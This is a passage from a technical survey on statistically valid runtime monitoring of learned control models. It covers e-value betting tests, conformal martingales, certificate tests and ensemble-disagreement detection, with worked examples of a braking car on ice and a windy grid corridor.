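A residual threshold fixes the false-alarm probability of a single test, but a monitor repeats its test at every step. Suppose the car's model is exactly right, with θ = 7 and independent Gaussian disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.025 m/s. After each step the monitor averages all the residuals so far and raises an alarm if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Each test has a false-alarm probability of 5%. The probability of at least one false alarm is 19% after ten steps, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, which is less than two minutes of driving, and it approaches 100% as the car keeps driving.

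The engineer can divide the 5% among the tests, for example by giving test number t a share proportional to 1/t². The shares add up to 5% even over an unlimited run, but they shrink quickly, so after an hour the average would have to be 6.7 standard errors from zero to raise an alarm.

An *anytime-valid* test keeps the probability of ever raising an alarm while the model is correct at or below α, however often and for however long someone checks the data. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) defines this property as validity at every stopping time, that is, under every rule for ending the test that uses only the data seen so far.

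### Wealth as a measure of evidence

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, build such tests for systems with a finite list of states, including the interval MDPs that some shields use. After every history, the model gives a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each transition it fixes a payoff e(x) for every possible next state x, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurred. A bet is *fair* if

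Σ p(x)·e(x) ≤ 1 for every distribution p in the set.

Statisticians call payoffs with this property *e-values*. The wealth is a running score of evidence against the model. As long as the real next-state distribution lies in the set at every step, the wealth cannot grow in expectation, which makes it a *test supermartingale*. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 5%.

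The guarantee comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. For every process that the model allows,

P(W_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α,

where W_t is the wealth after t steps. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 1/α, by setting every later payoff to 1. These bets are fair too, so the expected wealth at any time T is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that the wealth has reached 1/α by time T. Wealth is never negative, so its expected value is at least p·(1/α). Therefore p/α ≤ 1, and p ≤ α. Nothing in this bound depends on T, so it also holds for an unlimited run. The real distribution may change from step to step and depend on the whole history, provided it stays in the set.

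The wealth also measures the evidence against the model as it builds up, whereas an ordinary test gives only a yes or a no. If the model is correct, the wealth has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5, so a supervisor could treat 5 as an early warning. *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) explains that results from separate runs can be multiplied. Two drives that each end with a wealth of 5 give a combined wealth of 25, which is enough for an alarm at α = 5%.

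### The windy corridor

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. In the basic model, the agent reaches the cell it aimed for with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves one cell the other way. To allow for error, the engineers assume only that the probability of success lies in the interval [0.65, 0.85]. In the real environment, wind adds 0.2 to the agent's probability of moving right, whichever way it aims. Moves to the right therefore succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the interval.

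Suppose the agent always moves right, and the monitor sets a payoff of 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. The largest expected payoff under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. Each success raises the wealth by 10%, and each slip cancels nearly ten successes. Since wealth is a product of payoffs, its logarithm is a sum, and the long-run growth per step is the expected logarithm of the payoff:

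0.95·log(1.1) + 0.05·log(0.4) ≈ 0.045.

The wealth reaches 20 after about log(20)/0.045 ≈ 67 steps. If the real probability were 0.85, the same sum would be −0.056, and the wealth would shrink by more than 5% per step.

A bet with a higher expected payoff can be worse. Paying 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and in the windy corridor its expected payoff is 1.12. But a single slip loses all the wealth, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which has a probability of 38%. If the real probability of success were 0.85, the chance of this would be 4.6%, just under the allowed 5%.

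A fixed bet also loses wealth while the model is correct. If the corridor is calm for the first 100 steps, with a success probability of 0.75, and then the wind starts, the bet of 1.1 and 0.4 needs about 420 windy steps to reach a wealth of 20, instead of 67. For changes that begin partway through a run, statisticians can build a variant called an *e-detector* from any test supermartingale.

The same method works for the car if the engineer assumes a distribution for the disturbance, not only a bound. In this example, the dry set is [6, 8], the disturbances are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the car brakes gently at u = 0.05. At each step, the monitor divides the probability density of the measured speed under θ = 3 by its density under θ = 6 and uses this ratio as the payoff. The bet is fair for the whole dry set. On ice, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average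 of 0.18 per step, so the alarm comes after about 17 steps, or 34 m at 20 m/s. A single step provides little evidence because the two predictions differ by only 0.015 m/s, but the evidence accumulates. Without braking, the two predictions are the same, so every payoff equals 1 and the wealth stays constant.

The stronger assumption can also cause an alarm on a dry road. A downhill slope of 1.5% adds about 0.015 m/s at every step. Set-membership identification would allow for this because it is well within the disturbance bound of ±0.05, but the betting monitor cannot distinguish a car with θ = 6 on this slope from a car on ice.

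### Learning what to bet on

The payoffs in these examples depend on knowing roughly how the real system differs from the model. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) shows how a monitor can bet without that knowledge. The paper tests whether data come from a single known *Markov chain*, a system whose next state depends only on the current state and chance. At every step, the monitor estimates the next-state probabilities q̂ from earlier transitions and sets the payoff to q̂(x)/p(x), where p is the model's prediction. Under the model, the expected payoff is the sum of p(x)·q̂(x)/p(x) over all x, which is the sum of q̂(x), or 1. The bet is therefore fair however bad the estimate is, so a poor estimate delays the alarm but doesn't raise the false-alarm level. As α shrinks, the expected time to an alarm with a good enough estimator approaches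 that of a test given the real chain from the start. The test runs until the data contradict the model and never declares the model correct, which suits a monitor for a system that usually works normally.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) builds a similar test into a control policy and averages over many alternative chains instead of estimating one. The expected time to reject a wrong chain grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so a much smaller α delays the alarm only moderately. In the windy corridor with the bet of 1.1 and 0.4, lowering α from 5% to 0.5% raises the time to an alarm from 67 steps to 118.

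A single model learned from data is almost certainly a little wrong, so a test of that model alone would eventually raise an alarm over an error too small to matter. In *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, Sethi, Kavali and colleagues (2026) instead test a whole set of Markov chains. Their algorithm counts the transitions, finds the chain in the set that fits the counts best, and measures how much worse it fits than the observed frequencies. It raises an alarm when this gap exceeds log(1/α) plus an allowance for overfitting, where α is the false-alarm level. They prove that, as α approaches zero, no test with the same false-alarm level has a shorter expected time to an alarm. The result requires a chain with finitely many states that keeps returning to all of them.

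They applied the test to an assumption that many reinforcement learning algorithms make, that the transition probabilities are linear in known features. On Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, the evidence against linearity grew steadily whether they used three, five or seven features, and fastest with three. They also tested whether a sampling algorithm had its intended long-run distribution. When it did, the test raised no false alarms in 100 runs, and they suggest that the threshold may be conservative.

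Kurečka and colleagues combine the two ideas. For each estimate q̂, their monitor finds the closest distribution p* in the model's set and sets the payoff to q̂(x)/p*(x), which is fair under every distribution in the set. In the corridor, an estimate of 0.95 gives p* = 0.85 and payoffs of 1.12 and 0.33, and an agent that always moves right would trigger an alarm after about 59 steps. If the estimate lies inside the set, p* equals the estimate and every payoff is 1, so the monitor's wealth does not change.

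### Measuring agreement instead of testing it

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every model is wrong and estimates how well a given model predicts. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes, not between an AI system's goals and human ones.

After each transition, a *scoring rule* compares the predicted distribution with the state that occurred. The Brier score, for example, sums the squared differences between each state's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the state occurred and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the model predicts a success with probability 0.75, a success scores 0.125 and a slip scores 1.125. The monitor reports the average score with an interval around it. The interval has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the true expected average at every step of an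 unlimited run. For the corridor model, the interval would be about ±0.40 after 100 steps and ±0.08 after 1,000.

An average score is hard to interpret alone. If the corridor model were correct, its expected score would be 0.375. When the agent always moves right in the wind, the model is wrong, yet its average score improves to 0.175 because the outcomes are easier to predict. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also built a *differential* monitor, which compares two models on the same data. On eight benchmark chains, they used it to compare wrong models with the true chain. A model with inverted probabilities, which makes rare transitions common, lost the comparison after an average of 29 to 52 observations, depending on the chain. A model with small random errors was harder to distinguish from the true chain, and in three of the eight chains the comparison was still inconclusive after 1,000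 observations.

A weighted version of the monitor counts some transitions more than others. In one example, the model wrongly implies that the system can never leave a certain safe region. With most of the weight on transitions out of this region, the monitor detected the error sooner than the unweighted one. In another example, the model was wrong only about transitions that did not affect the property of interest, and the weighted monitor did not distinguish the model from the real system. An engineer could use such weights to ignore harmless mismatches like the unusually good tyres with θ = 9.

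### Three kinds of bets compared

Kurečka and colleagues compared betting on a score with two other designs, using a corridor of 13 cells and an agent that chooses "left" 90% of the time. Moves to the left give weaker evidence because their real success probability, 0.55, is closer to the model's interval in Kullback–Leibler divergence than the 0.95 for moves to the right. The logarithm of the wealth can grow by about 0.021 per left move and 0.051 per right move. Even a monitor that knows the wind exactly therefore needs about 130 steps on average to detect the error, compared with fewer than 70 if the agent always moved right.

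| What the bets depend on | Steps to alarm, best fixed rule | Steps to alarm, rule learned while running |
|---|---|---|
| Current cell, action and next cell | – | About 2,100 |
| Score of the prediction | About 650 | About 1,200 |
| Prediction and coordinates of the cells | About 175 | About 350 |
| Complete knowledge of the wind | About 130 | – |

The transition-wise monitor, a version of the test by Fields and colleagues, would eventually find the best possible bets. But it estimates the probabilities separately for every cell and action, although the wind is the same everywhere, so it uses most of the 2,100 steps to learn the same wind probabilities 13 times. The test by Sethi and colleagues is even slower. For 13 states, its overfitting allowance is about 570 after 2,100 steps, while log(1/α) is only 3 at α = 5%. The test is optimal in the limit as α approaches zero, because log(1/α)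 then outgrows every other term.

Score-based bets have few parameters to learn, but they use only the probability that the model gave to the outcome and ignore which outcome it was. In the corridor, the model predicts the same probabilities for both actions, so these bets can only distinguish a success from a slip. With 90% left moves, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.59, below the model's lower limit of 0.65. The best possible bets of this kind would raise an alarm after about 380 steps, and the particular scoring rule needed 650 even with its best setting.

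If the agent chooses left and right equally often, the success rate is 0.75, as the basic model predicts. The errors for the two actions cancel, so a score-based monitor has no bet that gains wealth on average, however long it runs. It also has no such bet under any random policy that goes left between 25% and 75% of the time, because the overall success rate then stays between 0.65 and 0.85. The wind is equally strong in all these cases, and a monitor that distinguishes left from right can detect it.

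The coordinate-based monitor can make the same bet, "further right", in every cell, so it pools evidence from the whole corridor. This works because the engineer chose features that capture how the model is wrong. If the wind blew left in one cell and right in the next, betting on the same direction everywhere would gain little, and the transition-wise monitor would have the advantage.

### Betting with many rules at once

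The coordinate-based monitor learns through a mixture of 300 randomly drawn betting rules. Each rule starts with a wealth of 1, and the monitor's wealth is the average across the rules. An average of test supermartingales is also a test supermartingale, so the false-alarm level holds. Rules that gain wealth come to dominate the average, and each rule that loses wealth lowers the average by at most its initial share.

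If the best of the 300 rules reaches a wealth of 6,000, the average is at least 20 even if all the others have lost everything. Since log(6,000) is 2.9 times log(20), the alarm takes at most about 2.9 times as long as it would with the best rule in the sample. Kurečka and colleagues prove a related result for a mixture over all the rules in their family. The logarithm of the mixture's wealth falls behind that of any fixed rule by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time, so as α shrinks, the extra delay becomes a negligible fraction of the total time to the alarm.

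They tested the mixture on 23 simulated environments, of which 18 were standard verification benchmarks, such as communication protocols, and five were windy grid worlds. They distorted the models in different ways and widened them by different amounts to create 925 cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps. The model, or its interval, was correct in 148 cases, and in each of these every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the allowed 5%.

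The missed-detection rates pool the 210,221 runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The mixture missed 5.0% of these runs, the score-based monitor 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. These rates exclude some 40,000 runs in which the reference monitor raised no alarm, so they are not miss rates over all runs with a wrong model. The mixture's gain in speed was smaller. It was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of the runs and slower in 11.6%, and faster than the transition-wise monitor in 20.4% and slower in 12.0%. Most of the other runs were ties.

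The mixture in this comparison used only the predicted probabilities. In the grid worlds, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the wind, bringing the total to 5.6 times that of the transition-wise monitor. The wind in these worlds always blew in one direction, so the test favoured monitors that used coordinates. Computing time was not an obstacle because even the slowest monitor took only 6.5 milliseconds per step in the most demanding environment.

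### Whether another kind of monitor could do better

A monitor can also combine the whole history in a more complicated way than multiplying payoffs, and some testing problems require this. Statisticians then use *e-processes*. For each distribution in the set, an e-process must stay at or below a test supermartingale for that distribution. This supermartingale can differ between distributions, and the e-process doesn't have to be a supermartingale itself. Ville's inequality still gives an alarm threshold of 1/α.

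Kurečka and colleagues prove that their setting doesn't need this extra generality. For every monitor with false-alarm level α, there is a betting monitor with the same level that raises its alarm no later on any history possible under the model. The theorem has three conditions:

- The system has finitely many states and actions.
- Each set of next-state distributions is a convex polytope, as it is when the model gives an interval for each probability.
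- The model restricts each step separately, so the distribution after one history places no limit on the distribution after another.

The theorem shows that a suitable betting monitor exists, but not how to find it or how soon it raises an alarm. How quickly any test can detect a given mismatch is a separate question.

The braking car doesn't meet these conditions. Its speed is continuous, so the engineer would have to round it to a finite grid and allow for the rounding in the sets. Restricting each step separately also discards the assumption that θ is constant, so a betting monitor for such a model can't use the conflict between speed drops of 0.56 and 0.74 m/s under full braking.

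Fair bets also require a probability for every outcome, which engineers rarely have for a complicated machine. One response is to accept a false-alarm level that holds only approximately, and only once there are enough data. *Asymptotic e-processes* (2026) develops anytime-valid tests of this kind. Conformal methods and direct tests of the safety certificate don't need a full distribution because they bet on a single number per step, such as the prediction error or the barrier loss.

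## Monitoring the guarantee without a full probabilistic model

Engineers without a probability distribution for the disturbance can still compare the latest prediction error with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the latest error should be no more likely than the others to be extreme, whatever their distribution.

### Ranking prediction errors

Suppose the car has recorded n prediction errors, or *scores*, and then measures a new one. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, rank the new score with a *conformal p-value*:

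p = (number of larger scores + U·number of equal scores) / (n + 1).

The new score counts as one of the equal scores, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the new error is larger than all 99 earlier ones, p lies between 0 and 0.01.

The method assumes the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning every reordering of the record is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If each new score also joins the pool for later comparisons, successive p-values are independent, and a monitor can bet on them. Prinster and colleagues use the payoff 1 + s·(p − 0.5), where s is −1, 0 or 1. Its average over uniform p-values is 1, so the bet is fair. With s = −1, the payoff is nearly 1.5 for an unusually large error and 0.5 for an unusually small one.

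The product of the payoffs is a *conformal test martingale*. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the scores are exchangeable. If the road freezes after 99 dry braking steps and the car keeps braking fully, the p-values stay close to 0, and the martingale with s = −1 reaches 20 in about eight steps.

### Why feedback breaks exchangeability

The test checks the order of the record, which a controller can affect even when the dynamics don't change. Suppose the car's model uses θ = 6 on a road where θ is always 7. Both values lie in the dry set, so a guarantee proved for the whole set still holds. The measured speed minus the predicted speed is −0.1·u + w, which lies within ±0.05 while the car cruises and between −0.15 and −0.05 when it brakes fully.

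Now suppose the car starts by cruising and brakes fully only after a gust pushes it over its speed limit. It may record an error of +0.04 followed by −0.12, but never the reverse, because the first step is always a cruising step. The two orders have different probabilities, so the record is not exchangeable.

Feedback alone does not break exchangeability. If the model were exact and the disturbances were independent draws from one distribution, every error would equal the disturbance w, and the record would be exchangeable under any controller. But a learned model's errors usually vary with the state and action, so a policy that starts braking harder also changes the errors. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* gives this dependence between controller and data as a reason for using e-values instead of conformal prediction.

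### Reweighting past errors

Prinster and colleagues allow for changes in the inputs by weighting the scores unequally. The p-value becomes the total weight of the larger scores, with ties broken as before. Each weight is proportional to how much more common that score's input is now than when the score was recorded. For the car, the input is the current speed and brake command, and the outcome is the next speed.

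Suppose 90 of 100 recorded errors come from cruising and 10 from braking, and every braking error is larger than every cruising error. The car now brakes half the time. A typical braking error ranks in the top 5% of the unweighted pool, so the errors seem to have grown. After reweighting, braking errors carry half the total weight, and the same error ranks in the top 25%.

The false-alarm level holds if the weights are right, the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, and the data satisfy *bag sufficiency*, meaning that each new observation depends on earlier ones only through their unordered collection. The first four versions of the paper omitted this last condition, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniform but the third depends on the second. The condition is a serious obstacle for control, because a car's next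 speed depends on its latest speed, which the unordered collection does not identify. The weights can correct for a policy that brakes more often, but the theorem does not cover the feedback loop.

The experiments used tabular and image data, not control systems. In one test on a medical survey, the researchers changed the mix of respondents after 500 of 3,000 observations. The unweighted martingale raised alarms even though the prediction intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended, while the weighted martingale raised none. On images with brightness distortions, the weighted martingale raised an alarm when the distortion was severe but not when it was mild. When the relation between input and outcome changed, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 observations on average to raise an alarm, depending on the dataset. A sequential test of how often the intervals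 missed took 537 to 803 at the same false-alarm level of 1%.

Prinster and colleagues also run a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between input and outcome has probably changed, which for the car means that its dynamics have changed. If both raise an alarm, the system has probably moved into conditions too unfamiliar for the weights to correct for.

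### Comparing with a fixed reference set

As new scores join the pool, a lasting change gradually starts to look normal. After 99 dry errors and 99 icy ones, another icy error has an average p-value of 0.25, and after 900 icy errors the average rises to 0.45. By then, the bet that at first returned nearly 1.5 times the stake returns only about 1.05 times.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method by Shaer and colleagues that compares every new score with a fixed reference set. This removes the contamination but introduces a bias, because a finite reference set never matches the true distribution exactly. The average p-value may be 0.52 instead of 0.5 even when nothing has changed, and a monitor that bets on this difference would eventually raise a false alarm. The method therefore subtracts a penalty from each payoff, proportional to the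 size of the bet and to the uncertainty about the reference distribution. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a bet gains on average only if the mean p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.043.

If the reference set falls within its confidence band, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. There is a 5% chance that it does not, so the overall bound for α = 5% is 9.75%. The theorem assumes that normal scores are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference set, so it does not solve the problem of feedback.

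Liu and colleagues keep part of the initial wealth in reserve for bets that start later, because a monitor that bets during a long normal period loses wealth. In one simulation, the scores shifted by one standard deviation after 4,000 normal observations. Their method detected 90% of these shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. On images that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for Liu and colleagues' method and 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method.

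### Adjusting the allowance instead of raising an alarm

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced and Kwon and colleagues used in their shield, does not need exchangeability. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict collisions. The monitor forecasts the next five states and computes a safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance C_t.

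The allowance is the (1 − δ_t) quantile of past errors, where an error is the amount by which a forecast overstated the margin. After each step, the monitor updates δ_t by the rule

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ·(δ − e_t),

where δ is the target share of misses and γ the learning rate. The value e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With their settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which tends to enlarge the allowance, and every other step raises it by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one step in ten is a miss.

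Adding up the updates over T steps gives

share of misses − δ = (δ_1 − δ_{T+1}) / (γ·T).

The level δ_t cannot fall below −γ, because a negative level makes the allowance infinite, so no miss can occur. If δ_1 = 0.1, the share of misses after T steps is therefore at most 0.1 + 21/T. The bound is 20.5% after 200 steps, the maximum length of the model-car simulations, and 11% after 2,100. It holds however the data arise, including under feedback.

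However, it limits only the average miss rate. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 steps and approaches an obstacle in 100 of them. If the allowance fails only at those 100 steps, the miss rate is 10%, as intended, but the car has no protection as it approaches the obstacle. In 200 simulated runs of a robot in a maze, *Anytime-Valid Certification* tested an adaptive conformal method with a target of 30% misses on average. In 99.5% of the runs, the risk of a miss exceeded 30% at one or more steps.

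A larger allowance also causes more false alarms. To reduce them, Lin and colleagues save the trajectories that the monitor predicted badly and train extra predictors on them. In simulations of a model car with five of its 21 laser rays missing, a monitor without an allowance predicted 48% of the safety violations, and one with ordinary conformal prediction predicted 56%. Combining an adaptive allowance with the extra predictors did better than the alternatives in nearly all the cases tested, although the monitor received error-free data on the car's state and the obstacles.

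Adjusting predictions and testing for violations use much the same evidence. The test in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies to any loss z between 0 and 1 whose expected value should stay below a limit r. A method that adjusts adds up the differences z − r and changes its predictions accordingly. The test uses the same differences to bet, with payoff 1 + λ·(z − r), where the monitor chooses the stake λ before each step. The bet is fair as long as the expected loss, given the past, is at most r. The data may shift or depend on the controller in any way, because the test only checks whether the risk stays within its limit.

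### Testing the certificate itself

The same kind of bet can test the condition a safety proof depends on. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function of the state whose expected value must fall by a specified amount, or at least not rise, at each step. Such functions can prove, for example, that a system will reach its target or that it is unlikely to enter a dangerous region. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the condition on the expected value still holds as the system runs.

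Their example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forwards or slips 0.01 backwards. On flat ground it slips with probability 1/4, so its distance from the target, which serves as f, falls by 0.005 per step on average. An unexpected hill between positions 3 and 7 makes slips more likely. A single slip doesn't show that the robot is on a hill, so the monitor scores every step, giving 3/4 for a slip and −1/4 for a forward step. The average score is zero on flat ground and positive on the hill. After each step, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 plus the stake times the score. With a stake of 0.5, it multiplies its wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

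The test does not require a distribution for the next state, but the engineer must know how far f can fall in one step to size the bets so that the wealth never becomes negative. The probability of raising an alarm before the expected decrease has ever failed is then at most α.

Small violations take a long time to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound on the number of observations needed that grows as 1/m², where m is the average score during the violation. For m = 0.1, an alarm level of 5% and a 95% chance of detection, the bound is about 4,800 observations, even if all the initial wealth goes into a suitable bet.

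They also tested the monitors on simulated control systems, with 50 runs per setting. Weakening a linear controller's commands by 5% violated the certificate at every step, yet three versions of the monitor raised alarms in only 12 to 19 of the 50 runs. A 20% reduction triggered alarms in all 50, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the version. At the car's ten steps per second, that many observations would take about two to four minutes.

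Violations that occur only in certain states are harder to detect, because data from other states dilute the evidence for them. In a simulated building with an 8% heating loss, the certificate failed at a quarter of the observations. A monitor that set its stakes using the scores of nearby states detected the violations in every run, after a median of 3,043 observations. Versions that weighted all past scores equally or favoured recent ones never detected them.

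### Certifying a smaller margin

A controller can start with a large safety margin and reduce it once the data justify doing so, instead of waiting for evidence against a guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Certification* applies this to the barrier loss Y, the amount by which the barrier function falls short of its predicted value. For each candidate margin c, it tests the null hypothesis that Y exceeds c with probability at least r. The test's payoff is 1 + λ·(r − Z), where Z is 1 if Y exceeded c and 0 otherwise.

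With r = 10% and λ = 0.5, each step without an exceedance multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. Since 1.05^62 is about 20.6, a run of 62 steps without an exceedance certifies the margin at a 5% error level. One exceedance cancels the gain from about 12 steps without one. Certifying one margin also certifies every larger candidate, so testing several margins does not raise the error level.

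The certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point during the test. The car could certify a margin of 0.05 by cruising for 62 steps, and then have a loss of 0.45 when it first brakes fully on ice.

The method therefore makes two assumptions about the system:

- **A known safe margin.** The engineer knows a margin c_max that the loss never exceeds and that always leaves the filter at least one allowed action. For a car that may meet ice, this margin would have to cover a loss of 0.45, and the car would have to keep enough distance for it from the start.
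- **A bound on how fast the risk can rise.** The engineer knows how much the probability of an exceedance can increase when the state, the action or the disturbances change. The controller adds this increase to the certified risk and uses the smaller margin only if the total stays within a second, higher limit.

Suppose the certified risk is 25%, the limit is 30%, and the risk can rise by up to one percentage point for every 0.01 increase in the brake command. A certificate obtained while cruising then permits the smaller margin only for commands up to 0.05. The bound must also allow for changes in the disturbances, and a road that freezes between two steps could violate it without warning. If no certificate applies, the controller returns to c_max. It also regularly starts new tests so certificates can reflect current conditions.

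Under both assumptions, there is a chosen probability that the risk of an exceedance stays within the limit at all steps simultaneously. In the maze simulations, the certified controllers never exceeded the 30% limit in 200 runs per setting. With the most detailed bounds on how fast the risk can rise, and a certification threshold of 25%, the average margin fell to 52% of c_max and the robot finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. With the simplest bounds, the margin stayed at 97% of c_max and the robot saved no time.

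A 30% risk at each step is still high. The faster controller violated the barrier condition at 7.4% of steps, compared with none for c_max, although a violation does not necessarily take the robot outside the safe set. The paper also bounds the probability of leaving the safe set over a whole run. At a 30% limit and a 20% error level, this bound reaches the trivial value of 100% five steps after the earliest possible certificate.

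### Choosing between the model and the certificate

A test of the model can raise an alarm over an error that does not matter, such as unusually good tyres, which keep the barrier loss at zero during hard braking. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues changed gravity, pole length and pole mass in a cart-pole balancing task, the recorded movements often became far less probable under the training data, but in many of these cases the controller still kept the pole upright.

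Many such errors do not affect a test of the certificate, but some do. In the hill example, suppose the chance of slipping rises from 25% to at most 35%. The robot still advances by at least 0.003 per step on average, so it reaches its target, but the certificate requires 0.005, so the monitor may eventually raise an alarm. A certificate is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so its failure may mean only that the engineer needs a new proof.

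The certificate test can also miss evidence that a model test would use. When the car brakes gently on ice (u = 0.05), the bet on θ = 3 against θ = 6 raises an alarm after about 17 steps. The certificate test, which counts losses above a margin of 0.15, finds almost none because the average loss is about 0.02. It gains evidence only when the car brakes much harder, and by then the car may already be too close to the obstacle.

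An engineer can run both tests and split the false-alarm level between them. With 2.5% for each test, the wealth must reach 40 instead of 20, which delays the alarm on ice from about 17 steps to about 21.

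## Disagreement among learned models as a warning sign

The monitors described so far need a measured outcome, so they can react to a hard braking step only after the car has taken it. A controller that learned its dynamics model from data can also check beforehand whether that data covers the situation.

Such controllers belong to *model-based reinforcement learning*. A program records transitions, trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then plans or practises with the predictions instead of the real machine. The network produces a prediction for any input, even one unlike all its training data. Engineers therefore often train an *ensemble*, which is several networks trained on the same transitions from different random starting weights, often with different random resamples of the data. The networks make similar predictions when they have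 plenty of data, but usually disagree when they have too little to constrain them.

The usual measure of this spread is the *ensemble disagreement*. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write it as

d = (1/M)·Σ ‖x̂_m − x̄‖²,

where M is the number of networks, x̂_m is the next state that network m predicts and x̄ is the average prediction.

### Lack of data and noise in the world

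Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more arrive. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the world, such as gusts of wind, and remains however much data the program collects. If each network predicts a mean and a variance, the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means.

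The first part describes noise, and the second is the disagreement. The split is imperfect, because networks trained on noisy transitions also differ more in their means. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore uses the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*, which is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, the divergence is zero, however noisy that distribution is.

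Suppose three networks learned to predict the car's speed from dry-road drives at up to 35 m/s, and that gusts disturb the car more at high speed. The car now brakes fully:

| Speed (m/s) | Three predictions of the next speed | Noise each network predicts (standard deviation) | Disagreement | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.30, 19.32, 19.28 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 29.30, 29.42, 29.18 | 0.2 | 0.0096 | 0.11 |
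| 40 | 39.30, 39.60, 38.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

At 40 m/s, for example, the average prediction is 39.20, the deviations are 0.10, 0.40 and −0.50, and the mean of their squares is 0.14. The disagreement is 36 times as large at 30 m/s as at 20 m/s, although the networks have data for both speeds. The divergence, which accounts for the noise, is high only at 40 m/s, where the networks have no data.

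### Unfamiliar inputs and unexpected outcomes

Suppose the road freezes and the car brakes fully at 20 m/s. Disagreement depends only on the state and the action, which both look the same as in thousands of dry transitions. The networks again predict 19.30, 19.32 and 19.28, so the disagreement is again 0.0003. The real speed is about 19.70, so even the closest prediction is off by 0.38, or 15 times the predicted noise. The prediction error reveals the ice after one step, but the disagreement at this speed stays the same however often the car brakes.

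At 40 m/s on a dry road, the learned models disagree strongly, but the brakes work as usual and the models' average prediction is only 0.10 m/s away from the real speed of 39.30 m/s.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEDM, a detector based on the prediction error of an ensemble. Each network draws several possible next states from its predicted distribution, and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest of them. The score stays low if any sample comes close, so the test is weakest where the networks disagree. On ice at 40 m/s, the real speed would be 39.70, only 0.10 from the nearest of the three predictions, so the effect of the ice could look like ordinary noise. An engineer can therefore treat high disagreement as a sign that a small prediction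 error means little.

Changed dynamics can eventually raise the disagreement too, by taking the system into unfamiliar states. If the state includes the distance to an obstacle, a car still moving at 15 m/s a few metres from the obstacle is in a state missing from the dry-road data, but by then it is too late to stop. Networks that also take recent transitions as input can respond sooner, because their next input includes the icy braking step.

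### Experiments with changed dynamics

Researchers call this task *out-of-distribution detection* because the goal is to find data that differ from the training distribution. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the change exceeds a randomly chosen normal score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

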